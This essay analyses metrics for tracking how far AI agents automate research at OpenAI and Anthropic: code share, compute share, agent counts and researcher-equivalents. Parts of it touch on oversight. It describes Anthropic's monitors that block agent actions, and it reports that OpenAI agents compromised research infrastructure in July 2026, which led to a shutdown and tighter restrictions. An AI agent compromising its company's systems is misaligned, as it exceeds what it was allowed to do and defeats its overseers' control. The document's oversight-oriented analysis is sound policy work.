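Run lengths can also look surprisingly short. An Anthropic analysis quoted by Ftrain found that only one in a thousand Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. At the time, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic explained that METR's figure measures the time a human would need and assumes idealised conditions with no interaction, while in real use Claude stops to ask questions and people interrupt it.

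Measuring whole sessions instead of turns would create the opposite problem by overstating how long the agent works. Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, reports from Anthropic's October study of its own workforce that an agent spends 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer. At that rate, the agent would work for only two hours of a ten-hour session.

Counting actions avoids both difficulties. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which describes a 2025 study by the company, reports that the longest chain of actions Claude took without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August of that year. Human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though tasks became somewhat more complex. These changes suggest a shift towards delegation about a year before the index showed much AL4 work. These measures would be hard to turn into a legal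 threshold, however, because software updates can change what counts as one action.

The amount of work an agent does per instruction could also rise because a company's staff have become more expert. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A rise due to staff expertise is plausible at Anthropic, where Dominguez reports that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%.

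Another possible marker is the share of commands that agents run without a person approving them first, which a company could report. This share would understate delegation if people clicked "approve" without reading, since they would be delegating as much as people who had turned the prompts off. Commands that no person approved may also still have been checked by software. In August, according to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring system examined over a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed finished work and flagged about 100,000 conversations a week, of which people looked at roughly 50. A government would therefore want to know what kind of check the unapproved commands went through.

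Permission lists provide some of the same information by recording what company policy allows AI to do and with what approval. Chan and colleagues count them among the most feasible ways to start tracking how automation affects oversight. For example, a list might let an agent start small experiments freely but require a named person's consent for any run above a certain size. A rule could then require an alert if the company removed the need for consent.

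Such a trigger would have a definite date, an examiner could read both versions of the permission list, and no judge would have to tell AL3 from AL4. It could also come before behaviour changes, whereas the index records delegation only after it happens. But staff may leave a new permission unused for months, or let agents do things the list forbids. The list would therefore work best alongside the logs, which can show whether agents stay within it.

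### What a frozen task list misses

Freezing the list of tasks lets Anthropic compare one month with another, but the list will gradually cover less of the work. A list from July 2026 may well be out of date by early 2027. In the company's 2025 study, building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of Claude's use in six months, and 27% of the work staff did with Claude consisted of tasks nobody would otherwise have done.

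New work that AI leads would then go uncounted. Suppose the frozen list covers 100 units of work, 26 of them at AL4, and the staff add 20 units of a new kind, of which AI leads 18. The index stays at 26%, although AI now leads 44 of 120 units, or 37%. The February figure has the reverse problem, because it applies July's categories to work done five months earlier.

Epoch AI suggests that some human tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results, may disappear if AI systems have other ways to pass information to each other. AI might also make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss the most important activity. A company could keep the old list for comparison and draw up a new one every six months, reporting both results for the month in which they overlap. It could also report how much of a fresh sample of work fits none of the old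 categories, which would give some warning that the index was becoming less representative of the work being done.

A better list of categories would not solve the problem of how to weight them. If every category counts equally, the result depends on how finely someone divided the work. Splitting "write experiment code" into four categories gives it four times the weight. Epoch AI split tasks wherever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times, and it went into more detail on tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Those choices are sensible for forecasting, but they also affect any count that weights categories equally.

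Weighting tasks by the time researchers spend on them is less fair than it seems, because a task's weight falls when AI takes it over. Suppose debugging takes 10 hours of a researcher's 40-hour week, and an agent then does it with one hour of supervision. AI leads 25% of her work if the weights use her old hours, but only about 3% (1 hour of 31) if they use her new ones. Time weights would therefore have to come from a fixed period or from estimates of how long a person would have needed.

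Neither method accounts for how important the work is. A one-hour meeting that commits most of a company's computing power to a new model counts for less than an afternoon of tidying data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined what AI contributed to progress as well as how much work it did. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by helping researchers. In the parts of model training that matter most, AI was not yet producing major advances on its own, although staff reported "signs of life". Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

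If METR is right, an alert tied to the AL4 share could miss much of the acceleration, because AI can speed up researchers considerably while they still direct it closely at AL3. Adding AL3 work to the trigger would not solve this, because the combined share at Anthropic already exceeds 90% and has almost as little room to rise as code share.

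## The share of research compute used by AI agents

Agents' share of research compute can probably rise much further than their share of code. It also measures something scarcer, since an agent can easily write a thousand extra lines of code, but every chip it uses is unavailable to other projects. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research in the announcement that Wheatley covers. However, it is hard to decide which compute to attribute to the agents.

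### Where the compute goes

AI companies divide their compute between customers and research. For customers, the chips do inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Research has more varied uses. Suppose a company divides 100 units of research compute like this:

| Use | What the chips do | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Train a model on huge amounts of text | 20 |
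| Reinforcement learning | Have a model attempt tasks many times, then adjust it towards the attempts that worked | 30 |
| Experiments | Test ideas, mostly on a smaller scale | 30 |
| Evaluations | Measure what models can do and how they behave | 5 |
| Synthetic data | Have existing models write training material for new ones | 5 |
| Agents' inference | Run the agents that help staff with their work | 10 |

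These categories roughly follow the list that Chan and colleagues propose. They overlap in practice, because evaluating a coding agent mostly means running it, and a reinforcement learning run could be an experiment or the last stage of preparing a product.

Little is public about the real split. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024, before its researchers used agents much. Epoch AI combined reports of the company's total compute expenses with its own estimates of each released model's training cost. It concluded that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI notes that the difference between the reported cost categories "compute to train models" and "research compute amortization" is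 not obvious.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the estimate to two Chinese companies that disclosed their research compute when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These estimates are very uncertain. For example, one model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D compute budget outside the final runs, and much of that went to exploratory work that agents could plausibly take over. None of the three breakdowns lists agents' inference separately.

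The total is also growing fast. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 1.9 a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI puts the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. At that rate, agents' compute would have to triple in a year to keep the same share. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to expand its research compute to match. Agents' share could therefore stay flat even if they did much more work.

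### Inference or experiments

In the example, running the agents takes 10 of the 100 units, so their share is 10%. But agents also launch experiments. If they launched 60% of the experiments, they were responsible for another 18 units. Counting those units raises their share to 28%, even though the company and its agents are the same in both cases.

The narrow count, which covers only inference, is easier to produce because a company can meter the machines that run its agents. However, it leaves out the experiments that agents start, which account for most of the compute they use. An agent might use a few dollars of inference to plan an experiment that costs thousands. Experiments also show whether research ideas work, so the broad count, which includes them, is closer to what a government would want to know. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a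 record in August 2026. The rise was correlated with Codex use, though the company notes that its available compute had also grown a lot.

The broad count needs a definition of "launched". A researcher might choose 50 settings and have an agent submit the 50 jobs, or she might ask the agent to find good settings itself. The agent submits the jobs in both cases, but it chooses the experiments only in the second. If agents work through their users' accounts, the cluster's records may not show that an agent was involved. A workable rule would be to credit an experiment to an agent when no person approved that particular experiment before it started.

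The definition matters more for large training runs. Suppose an agent starts the company's 20-unit training run. A rule based only on who submitted the job would raise agents' share from 28% to 48%. But, as Chan and colleagues point out, such runs require months of planning and dedicated hardware, and the person who approved the plan had far more influence than the agent that started the run.

Reinforcement learning can distort the count even more, because the model generates a lot of text as it attempts its training tasks. When the tasks involve programming, it opens files, runs programs and tries again, just as a working agent does. A rule that refers only to "compute used by AI agents" could easily include all of this. If generating the attempts takes 24 of the 30 units and adjusting the model takes the other 6, the rule could count those 24 units as agent use.

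| What counts as agents' compute | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' inference | 10 | 10% |
| Agents' inference and the experiments they launched | 10 + 18 | 28% |
| Agents' inference and text generated in reinforcement learning | 10 + 24 | 34% |
| All three | 10 + 18 + 24 | 52% |

With a 50% threshold, the company would have to alert the government only under the broadest definition. Including reinforcement learning is hard to justify, since a model practising on set exercises isn't doing the company's research. Including it would also make the share jump whenever the company moved compute from other kinds of training to reinforcement learning. Training could be harder to separate from research if a company trained a model on unsolved research problems and kept the useful answers, but a rule could make an exception for that.

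The share also depends on which total the rule uses. If agents' inference takes 10 of the 100 units of research compute and customers use another 100 units, agents' inference is 10% of research compute but only 5% of all the company's compute. The second figure falls further as customers use more. A company could avoid most of these arguments by reporting each part separately: agents' inference, experiments that agents launched, reinforcement learning, other research and customer use. The government could then calculate whichever share it wanted and see which part had changed.

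### Compute distribution and capital share

Two of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics track how a company allocates its compute and its research budget. One, the distribution of compute usage, is a breakdown much like the one above. A shift towards internal inference would suggest more automation, especially if internal inference grew faster than inference for customers. If the 10 units for agents become 30 while customers' use stays the same, staff are probably relying on agents more, but if customers' use also triples, the company may simply have grown.

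Chan and colleagues rate this metric as moderately to highly feasible, because companies already track compute closely to manage costs. Most of the extra work would be classification. They suggest using one classifier to label the jobs staff send to the computing cluster and another for agent and chat logs.

The distribution can also shift for reasons unrelated to automation. Chan and colleagues mention efficiency gains, market conditions and investors' demands. If the company in the example spent a month lending its customers the 50 units it uses for large training runs and reinforcement learning, agents' inference would rise from 10% to 20% of research compute, even though the agents were doing no more work than before.

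Companies are likely to resist publishing the breakdown. Chan and colleagues consider it highly sensitive because it reveals how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. In 2024, many leading developers stopped disclosing the compute used for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Private access is more realistic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team reviewed training compute during its 11-week assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's published report were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

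The other metric, capital share, is the cost of research compute divided by all research spending, including salaries. As AI takes over work from people, spending should move from salaries to compute. Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly feasible because companies already track these costs for budgeting and tax. It is also less sensitive than the full breakdown.

Capital share is a weak sign of automation. Suppose a company spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on staff and other costs, for a capital share of 80%. If AI lets the company halve its staff and other costs, the share rises to 89%. If the company instead triples its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 92%, even though AI has replaced no staff. Chan and colleagues also list changes in compute prices and wasteful use of compute as possible causes of a rise. They suggest reading capital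 share together with the compute breakdown, to distinguish spending on inference from spending on training.

Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. If companies then bid up researchers' salaries, capital share could instead fall as automation advances. The companies' accounts may also be less comparable than they look. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's disclosed research compute spending includes fees to outside providers but not the cost of hardware it owns, while MiniMax rents all its compute.

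### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Tunguz (2026), an investor, gives the median for late March as $14, so it rose about fortyfold in under five months. OpenAI also reports that median use in its research department, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

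OpenAI calculated the dollar figures at API prices, the rates it charges outside developers. Fortune (2026) describes them as computing costs, but as The Rundown AI points out, they do not show what OpenAI itself pays to run the agents. They also leave out some usage, because OpenAI's tools change too quickly for its measurements to cover everything.

A rough calculation suggests that agents' inference was still a small part of OpenAI's research compute in August. The average researcher must have used at least $940 a day, since the top tenth used at least $7,000 each and the next four tenths at least $600. The average could well be a few thousand dollars. If 2,000 people averaged $3,000, they would use $6 million a day. That is about 4% of a $50 billion annual compute budget, which comes to $137 million a day, or 9% of research compute if research took half the budget. The headcount, the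 $3,000 average and research's share of the budget are guesses, and API prices probably overstate the cost. Even so, the narrow count was probably well below 50%, though it could change quickly after a fortyfold rise.

The experiments that agents launch could easily use more compute than the agents' own inference. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume, a researcher whose experiments kept 100 chips busy all day would use $4,800 of compute, eight times the cost of the median researcher's daily inference.

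Anthropic classified its research compute for one week, July 13 to 20, 2026. Safety work used about 6% of all research compute and about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12% as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which is probably a misreading. The difference matters because a trigger based on AI agents' share of research compute would require a figure close to the one EconoTimes describes.

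On the likelier reading, the two percentages still imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If it had used 60 of every 100 units, its safety work alone would have taken 7.2 units, more than the 6 that went to safety across the company. This upper limit is not very informative, and its meaning depends on whether "AI-driven" covers only the compute used to run the agents or also the compute used by their experiments.

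Anthropic's exercise shows that a company can sort a week of research compute by purpose, including whether AI drove the work. But one week may be unrepresentative. If a large training run starts the following week, every other category's share falls even if nobody changes how they work. An alert would need to use averages over a month or a quarter, and definitions that stay the same between reports. Another company might also sort the same jobs differently. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. If companies couldn't agree on what counted towards such a limit, it would be much harder to enforce than a reporting rule.

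Even an accurate share would be a poor measure of how much the agents contributed. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned that the 6% does not measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Agents' work can also need little compute. The Next Web describes an Anthropic project from April 2026 in which nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap on an AI safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents took 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute, which would be a tiny share of a research budget of billions.

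### Chip-hours, operations, dollars and tokens

The compute share also depends on the unit used to measure compute. Chip-hours are the hours for which a company assigns its chips to a job, whether or not the chips are busy. They are easy to record, but an old chip can do less computation in an hour than a new one. Anthropic runs its work interchangeably on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, according to Sozai's interview transcript *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, so its chip-hours would need converting to a common standard.

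Operations are the individual calculations that chips perform. Counting them adjusts for differences between chips, but it makes inference look smaller than it does in chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of their theoretical maximum speed in ordinary training but 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference. If agents take 10% of a company's chip-hours and their chips run at 10% of maximum speed while the rest run at 30%, the agents' share of operations is less than 4%, so a company that can choose the unit could truthfully report either number.

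Dollar measures of compute are easy to understand but depend on prices. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the cost of owning computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip would fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. Cheaper chips lower the cost of both agents and experiments, so they barely change agents' share of compute spending, but they lower capital share because salaries don't fall with chip prices.

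A fall in the cost of inference has a different effect, because it makes agents cheaper relative to other research. The headline of The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reports a fall of this kind. In the example, if agents did the same work for half the compute and the company gave the spare chips to experiments, agents' inference would drop from 10% to 5% of research compute. The effect on the amount of agent activity recorded would depend on the unit:

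| Unit | Same agent work, inference twice as efficient | Same agent work, chips at half the price |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Halves | No change |
| Operations | No change if the chips are just busier; falls if each token needs less calculation | No change |
| Dollars, at the company's cost | Halves | Roughly halves |
| Dollars, at API prices | Changes only if the company changes its prices | Changes only if the company changes its prices |
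| Tokens | No change | No change |

More efficient inference can also increase use. If halving the compute needed per task led staff to give agents four times as much work, agents' inference would take 20 units of compute instead of 10. If the share stays constant while inference becomes more efficient, agents are doing more work, which a government would miss if it looked only at the share.

Tokens measure the volume of agents' output better than the other units, but they cannot give a share of research compute by themselves, because most experiments don't produce comparable text. A token from a large model also takes more compute than one from a small model. Chip-hours, converted to a standard chip, are probably the best basis for the share, because companies already use them to divide machines between projects. Reporting tokens as well would show whether a falling share meant that agents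 were doing less work or using less compute per token.

### When compute moves between models

A rule might also go wrong if it counts only one model's compute, as a government might ask a company to do if it were worried about the company's newest system. OpenAI's figures from the summer of 2026 show how misleading that number could be.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training runs depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply. Until August 6, most of the remaining work on models in the class of Astra, a new OpenAI model, was meant to test safety and security improvements rather than make them more capable.

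On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the Astra-class reduction.

These percentages imply that, before the new restrictions, Astra-class models had about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute in the analysis. For every 100 units allocated before the restrictions, Astra's allocation fell from about 25 to 10 while other models' rose from about 75 to 87, so the total fell by only about 2%. A report on Astra alone would have suggested that this part of OpenAI's research had shrunk by more than half.

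OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers moving some of their training and experiments to other models, and that staff described doing so. The evidence covers one week and only the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analysed, so it doesn't show whether compute also moved to or from other kinds of research. It also doesn't directly measure agents' own inference, but researchers could just as easily switch their agents to an older model when a new one becomes harder to use. A compute-share trigger would therefore have to cover every model the company runs, with the breakdown by model as supporting detail.

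## Counting AI agents and converting them to researcher-equivalents

A count of agents is easier to picture than a share of compute, and unlike the share of code written by AI, it has no upper limit. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on a single internal platform. Those agents could be equivalent to a few hundred researchers or many thousands, depending on what counts as an agent, how long each one runs and how useful its work is.

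### What counts as one agent

Definitions of AI agents are vague and differ across fields, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). A law could count agents using at least four units. A session is one continuing exchange between a person and an agent, and it may stay open for days without activity. A process is a running program, and one session may start several. A model copy is a set of chips with the model loaded, and one copy can serve dozens of sessions at once. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. Wheatley describes agents delegating dozens of tasks to subagents, so including subagents could make the count many times larger.

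The result also depends on whether the company reports a peak, an average or a total. Suppose a researcher runs two agents for an eight-hour day, and one of them starts 12 subagents that each read a different log file for ten minutes.

| Measure | Without subagents | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number running | 2 | 14 |
| Average over the eight-hour day | 2 | 2.25 |
| Average over 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.75 |
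| Total running time | 16 hours | 18 hours |

The subagents raise the peak sevenfold but add only an eighth to the total running time. How a rule counts subagents would therefore matter a lot if the rule were based on the peak, but much less if it were based on running time, unless the subagents ran for hours.

Statistics on how many agents a person runs at once are usually peaks. For example, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Someone who does this for a minute counts the same as someone who does it all week. Adding up individual peaks would also overstate a company's peak, because people reach theirs at different times.

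### The two main disclosures

Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents comes from its September measurements of how it oversees agents. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, the count covers only the company's most-used internal platform, so it excludes agents on any other platforms. The count also isn't limited to research, so it may include agents that do accounting or customer support.

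OpenAI published figures showing that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the human total. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

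eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. That is about the same as one agent running round the clock for every researcher at work. eWeek also reports that the ratio includes subagents, although OpenAI says this explicitly only about its figures on how many agents each researcher runs at once.

The two companies' figures can't be compared directly. Anthropic counted agents at one time on one platform, while OpenAI added up running time across most of its research organisation's tools and divided it by human working time. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, which is a guess, its ratio would mean roughly 2,000 agents were running at an average moment in August. Anthropic would then seem to have had 15 times as many.

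Differences in definitions could explain most of that gap. Suppose 30,000 was a weekday peak and the average over day and night was 10,000. If half of those agents worked on something other than AI research, and half of the rest were waiting for a person to reply, 2,500 would be actively doing AI research. The true gap could also be larger than it looks, because Anthropic counted only one platform. A government that received both figures could not tell which company had automated more of its research.

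### From agents to researcher-equivalents

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of agent activity judged to be worth as much as one human researcher. Converting a count of agents into researcher-equivalents takes four factors:

researcher-equivalents = agents running × relative hours × relative speed × relative value

Relative hours are the hours an agent runs in a week divided by the hours in a human working week. If an agent never stops, it runs for 168 hours, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. Relative speed is how many hours of human work the agent completes in an hour. If it takes one hour to finish a job that would take a person four, its speed is 4. Relative value is how much that work is worth compared with the same amount of a researcher's work. It is low if the agent often fails, needs a lot of checking, or does things nobody would have paid a researcher to do.

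The table applies this to 30,000 agents. The ranges for speed and value are illustrative.

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents running | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 |
| Relative hours | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Relative speed | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Relative value | 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Researcher-equivalents | 150 | 252,000 | 1,680 |

A company can use its logs to narrow the range for hours, and it can time agents on jobs of known length to narrow the range for speed. If both turn out to be exactly 2, the 30,000 agents do as much work as 120,000 people, but they could still be equivalent to anywhere from 600 to 60,000 researchers.

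OpenAI's ratio already combines the number of agents with their hours, so converting it to researcher-equivalents requires only estimates of speed and value. The August ratio adds 0.31 researcher-equivalents per researcher if an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a researcher's workday, and 3.1 if the two are worth the same.

### What an hour of agent work is worth

Success rates are one guide to the value of agents' work. The Rundown AI reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and the agents complete 46% of them, they save her 13.8 hours of work before she checks the results. If checking takes half an hour per task, she gains 8.8 hours overall. If it takes an hour and a half, she loses 1.2 hours.

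The rate also varies by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference. The average value of an agent-hour could therefore change considerably if researchers delegated a different mix of tasks to the same agents.

Benchmarks are a poor substitute for this kind of internal data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that benchmark-based estimates of the length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models. Naam attributes part of the gap to selection, since benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. Using benchmark scores to value agents' work could therefore easily produce a large overestimate.

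Another approach is to ask researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI asked 101 people a question like this, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team for three months with frontier agents. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents is as good as a team of ten without them, so the agents replace four people. At October's average, the six would use about 34 agent-workdays a day in total. Each agent-workday would then be worth about 0.12 of a researcher's workday, a figure that combines speed and value.

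This is probably the most direct estimate that public figures allow, but it is fragile. The trade was hypothetical and lasted only three months, and a manager might assume that the weakest four would leave. The answer also depends a lot on which question is asked. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a collection of best guesses about the situation at the start of April, compares two. People might say that their current work would take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but they have moved towards tasks that AI makes easy, including many of low value. If asked instead what increase in their own working speed would be as good as having AI, they would say about 1.6 times for engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

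The April guess implies a much higher value per agent-workday than the October survey. OpenAI's agents ran for less than one workday per human workday at the time. If AI was worth an extra 0.6 of an engineer, and agents accounted for most of that, each agent-workday was worth more than 0.6 of an engineer's workday, at least five times the survey's figure. The gap may be due to the different questions and the focus on engineering. It may also be real, if researchers gave their first agents the most useful tasks.

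Tests could make the estimate more reliable for some kinds of work. METR (2026) has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which summarises how well an agent does on an optimisation problem, where the aim is to improve a score. METR illustrates it with NanoGPT, a small public program for training language models. Such a measure could help to value the hours agents spend making code faster or training cheaper. It would be much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because nobody can compute a score for that.

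### Starting from inference compute

A government could also estimate how many agents a company's chips could run without using the logs. It would divide the total number of tokens the chips can produce per second by the number that one agent uses per second.

A language model does roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, which is an adjustable number the model uses for that token. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests 1.2 trillion active parameters for a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, which would mean about 2.4 trillion operations per token. The same commenter puts an Nvidia H100 chip at about 2,000 trillion operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, which is within the range Denain and Wu assume for inference-heavy work, one chip produces about 83 tokens per second. If a working agent uses 50 tokens per second, one chip can run about 1.7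 agents.

OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would power almost 1.3 million such chips, by the commenter's rule of 200,000 chips per 300 megawatts. If the company used 5% of them for internal agents, it could run about 105,000 at once. That number would rise to 420,000 if the model were a quarter of the size, or fall to about 53,000 if the chips ran at 5% of their maximum speed instead of 10%. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to read prompts and files, which can be substantial for agents.

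Outsiders can estimate a company's power supply without its help, so this method is a useful check on reported numbers. But it measures capacity, and a company may use its chips for something else. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers, as guessed earlier, its actual average in August was about a fiftieth of the 105,000.

Estimates of this kind also need a value factor, which authors often assume. In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a "superhuman coder", equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Each copy is therefore worth 7.5 top coders, because the scenario supposes a system that outperforms every person. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models a world in which an AI perfectly substitutes for human researchers, so the value factor is 1. Both assumptions are reasonable in a study of the future,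 but an alert about today's agents should not assume a value factor, because the government needs to find out how those agents compare with human researchers.

### Why many agents are worth less than their sum

Even if one agent were worth one researcher, a thousand agents would be worth less than a thousand times as much, partly because they duplicate each other's work. Suppose there are 20 equally promising ideas and each agent picks one at random. Ten agents will try about 8 different ideas on average, and 40 agents will try about 17, so four times as many agents cover only about twice as many ideas. Copies of one model probably cover fewer ideas, because they tend to favour the same ones.

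Many tasks are also hard to divide. If a 40-hour project includes 10 hours of steps that must happen one after another, four agents need at least 17.5 hours, and adding more agents can't reduce the time below 10 hours. Dividing the work also takes skill, and *My picture of the present in AI* describes AIs as bad at delegating to subagents because they give overly specific instructions based on guesses or assume that the subagent knows things it hasn't been told.

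Agents also share the company's compute. If the cluster has room for 100 experiments a day, adding agents makes the queue longer. Extra labour can still help by making each experiment more informative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones. How much faster research goes depends on how labour and compute combine, so it can't be calculated from a researcher-equivalent figure alone.

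*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) tested agents working in parallel. Four agents did better than one on three of four tasks, and on one of these, a programming contest problem, their average best score was 21% higher. They brought no gain on the fourth task, nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Progress also slowed as the sessions got longer. On the contest problem, the second half of the budget improved the score by only 1.2%. Letting the agents communicate helped on some tasks but did not prevent the slowdown. The test covered only four tasks, and a 21% higher score need not mean 21% more research progress, but the results show that agents can keep running long after most of the gains have stopped.

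Economists often summarise these losses in an exponent, usually written λ (lambda). Doubling the labour doubles its effect if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1. OpenAI's August ratio was 3.1 agent-workdays for each researcher's workday. If an agent-hour is worth as much as a researcher's hour, that makes 4.1 workdays of labour in total. With λ at 0.4, those 4.1 workdays have about 1.76 times the effect of the researcher's workday alone (4.1^0.4).

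| λ | Effect of 4.1 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.33 times |
| 0.4 | 1.76 times |
| 0.6 | 2.33 times |
| 0.8 | 3.09 times |
| 1 | 4.1 times |

The 0.4 is illustrative, not measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* requires only that λ be no greater than 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses λ for the returns to scale on research inputs, stresses that the returns to research effort in frontier AI are difficult to estimate well. Both papers apply λ to research inputs as a whole, so even a good estimate from such a model would not transfer directly to labour alone. An exponent based on human researchers also might not fit agents, which can share notes instantly but may all make the same mistakes.

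The value of agents' work affects the result as much as the exponent does. If an agent-workday is worth 0.12 of a researcher-workday, as the survey implies, the August ratio raises labour to about 1.37 times its original level. With the exponent λ at 0.4, the resulting multiplier is only 1.13.

Making agents faster avoids much of this penalty. One agent that works ten times as fast does not duplicate its own work, and it also completes steps that must happen in order ten times as fast. Ten agents at normal speed, with λ at 0.4, are worth about 2.5 times one agent. The formula for researcher-equivalents gives the same result in both cases, so a company that reports the figure should also report how fast its agents work.

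The parallel penalty is separate from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that each idea can be found only once, and that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data. This would slow even a researcher working alone, so the same number of researcher-equivalents may achieve less in 2027 than in 2026, whatever the value of λ.

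### Which figure makes the best trigger

A count of agents is the weakest of the three options. It depends on whether subagents and idle sessions are included, and a company could change it by merging or splitting agents. A high peak may also last only minutes. A monthly average would be steadier, but a company that calculated it would already have the data to calculate total running time.

A researcher-equivalent figure is closest to what a government wants to know, but it depends too much on judgement. Suppose an alert were due when agents added one researcher-equivalent per human researcher. At October's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, OpenAI would reach that threshold if an agent-workday was worth more than about 0.18 of a researcher's workday. The survey's value of 0.12 would not trigger an alert, but the 0.6 implied by the April guess would put the company far past the threshold.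 The company could defend either value, and it would know which one triggered an alert when it chose between them.

The ratio of agent running time to human working time is probably the best trigger. OpenAI already calculates it, short-lived subagents barely affect it, and it is roughly comparable between large and small companies. It could also rise far above its current level.

The ratio has flaws. Like run length, it halves if agents do the same work twice as fast. An agent-hour is also not a constant unit. Between mid-August and October, OpenAI's average running time per researcher rose by about 84%, while the median researcher's use at API prices rose from just over $600 a day to $2,400. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that agents were using more tokens per hour, or more expensive ones. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling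 roughly every month* finds that this use has recently doubled about once a month. A company could report tokens or spending alongside the ratio so that a government could see when agents were doing more per hour.

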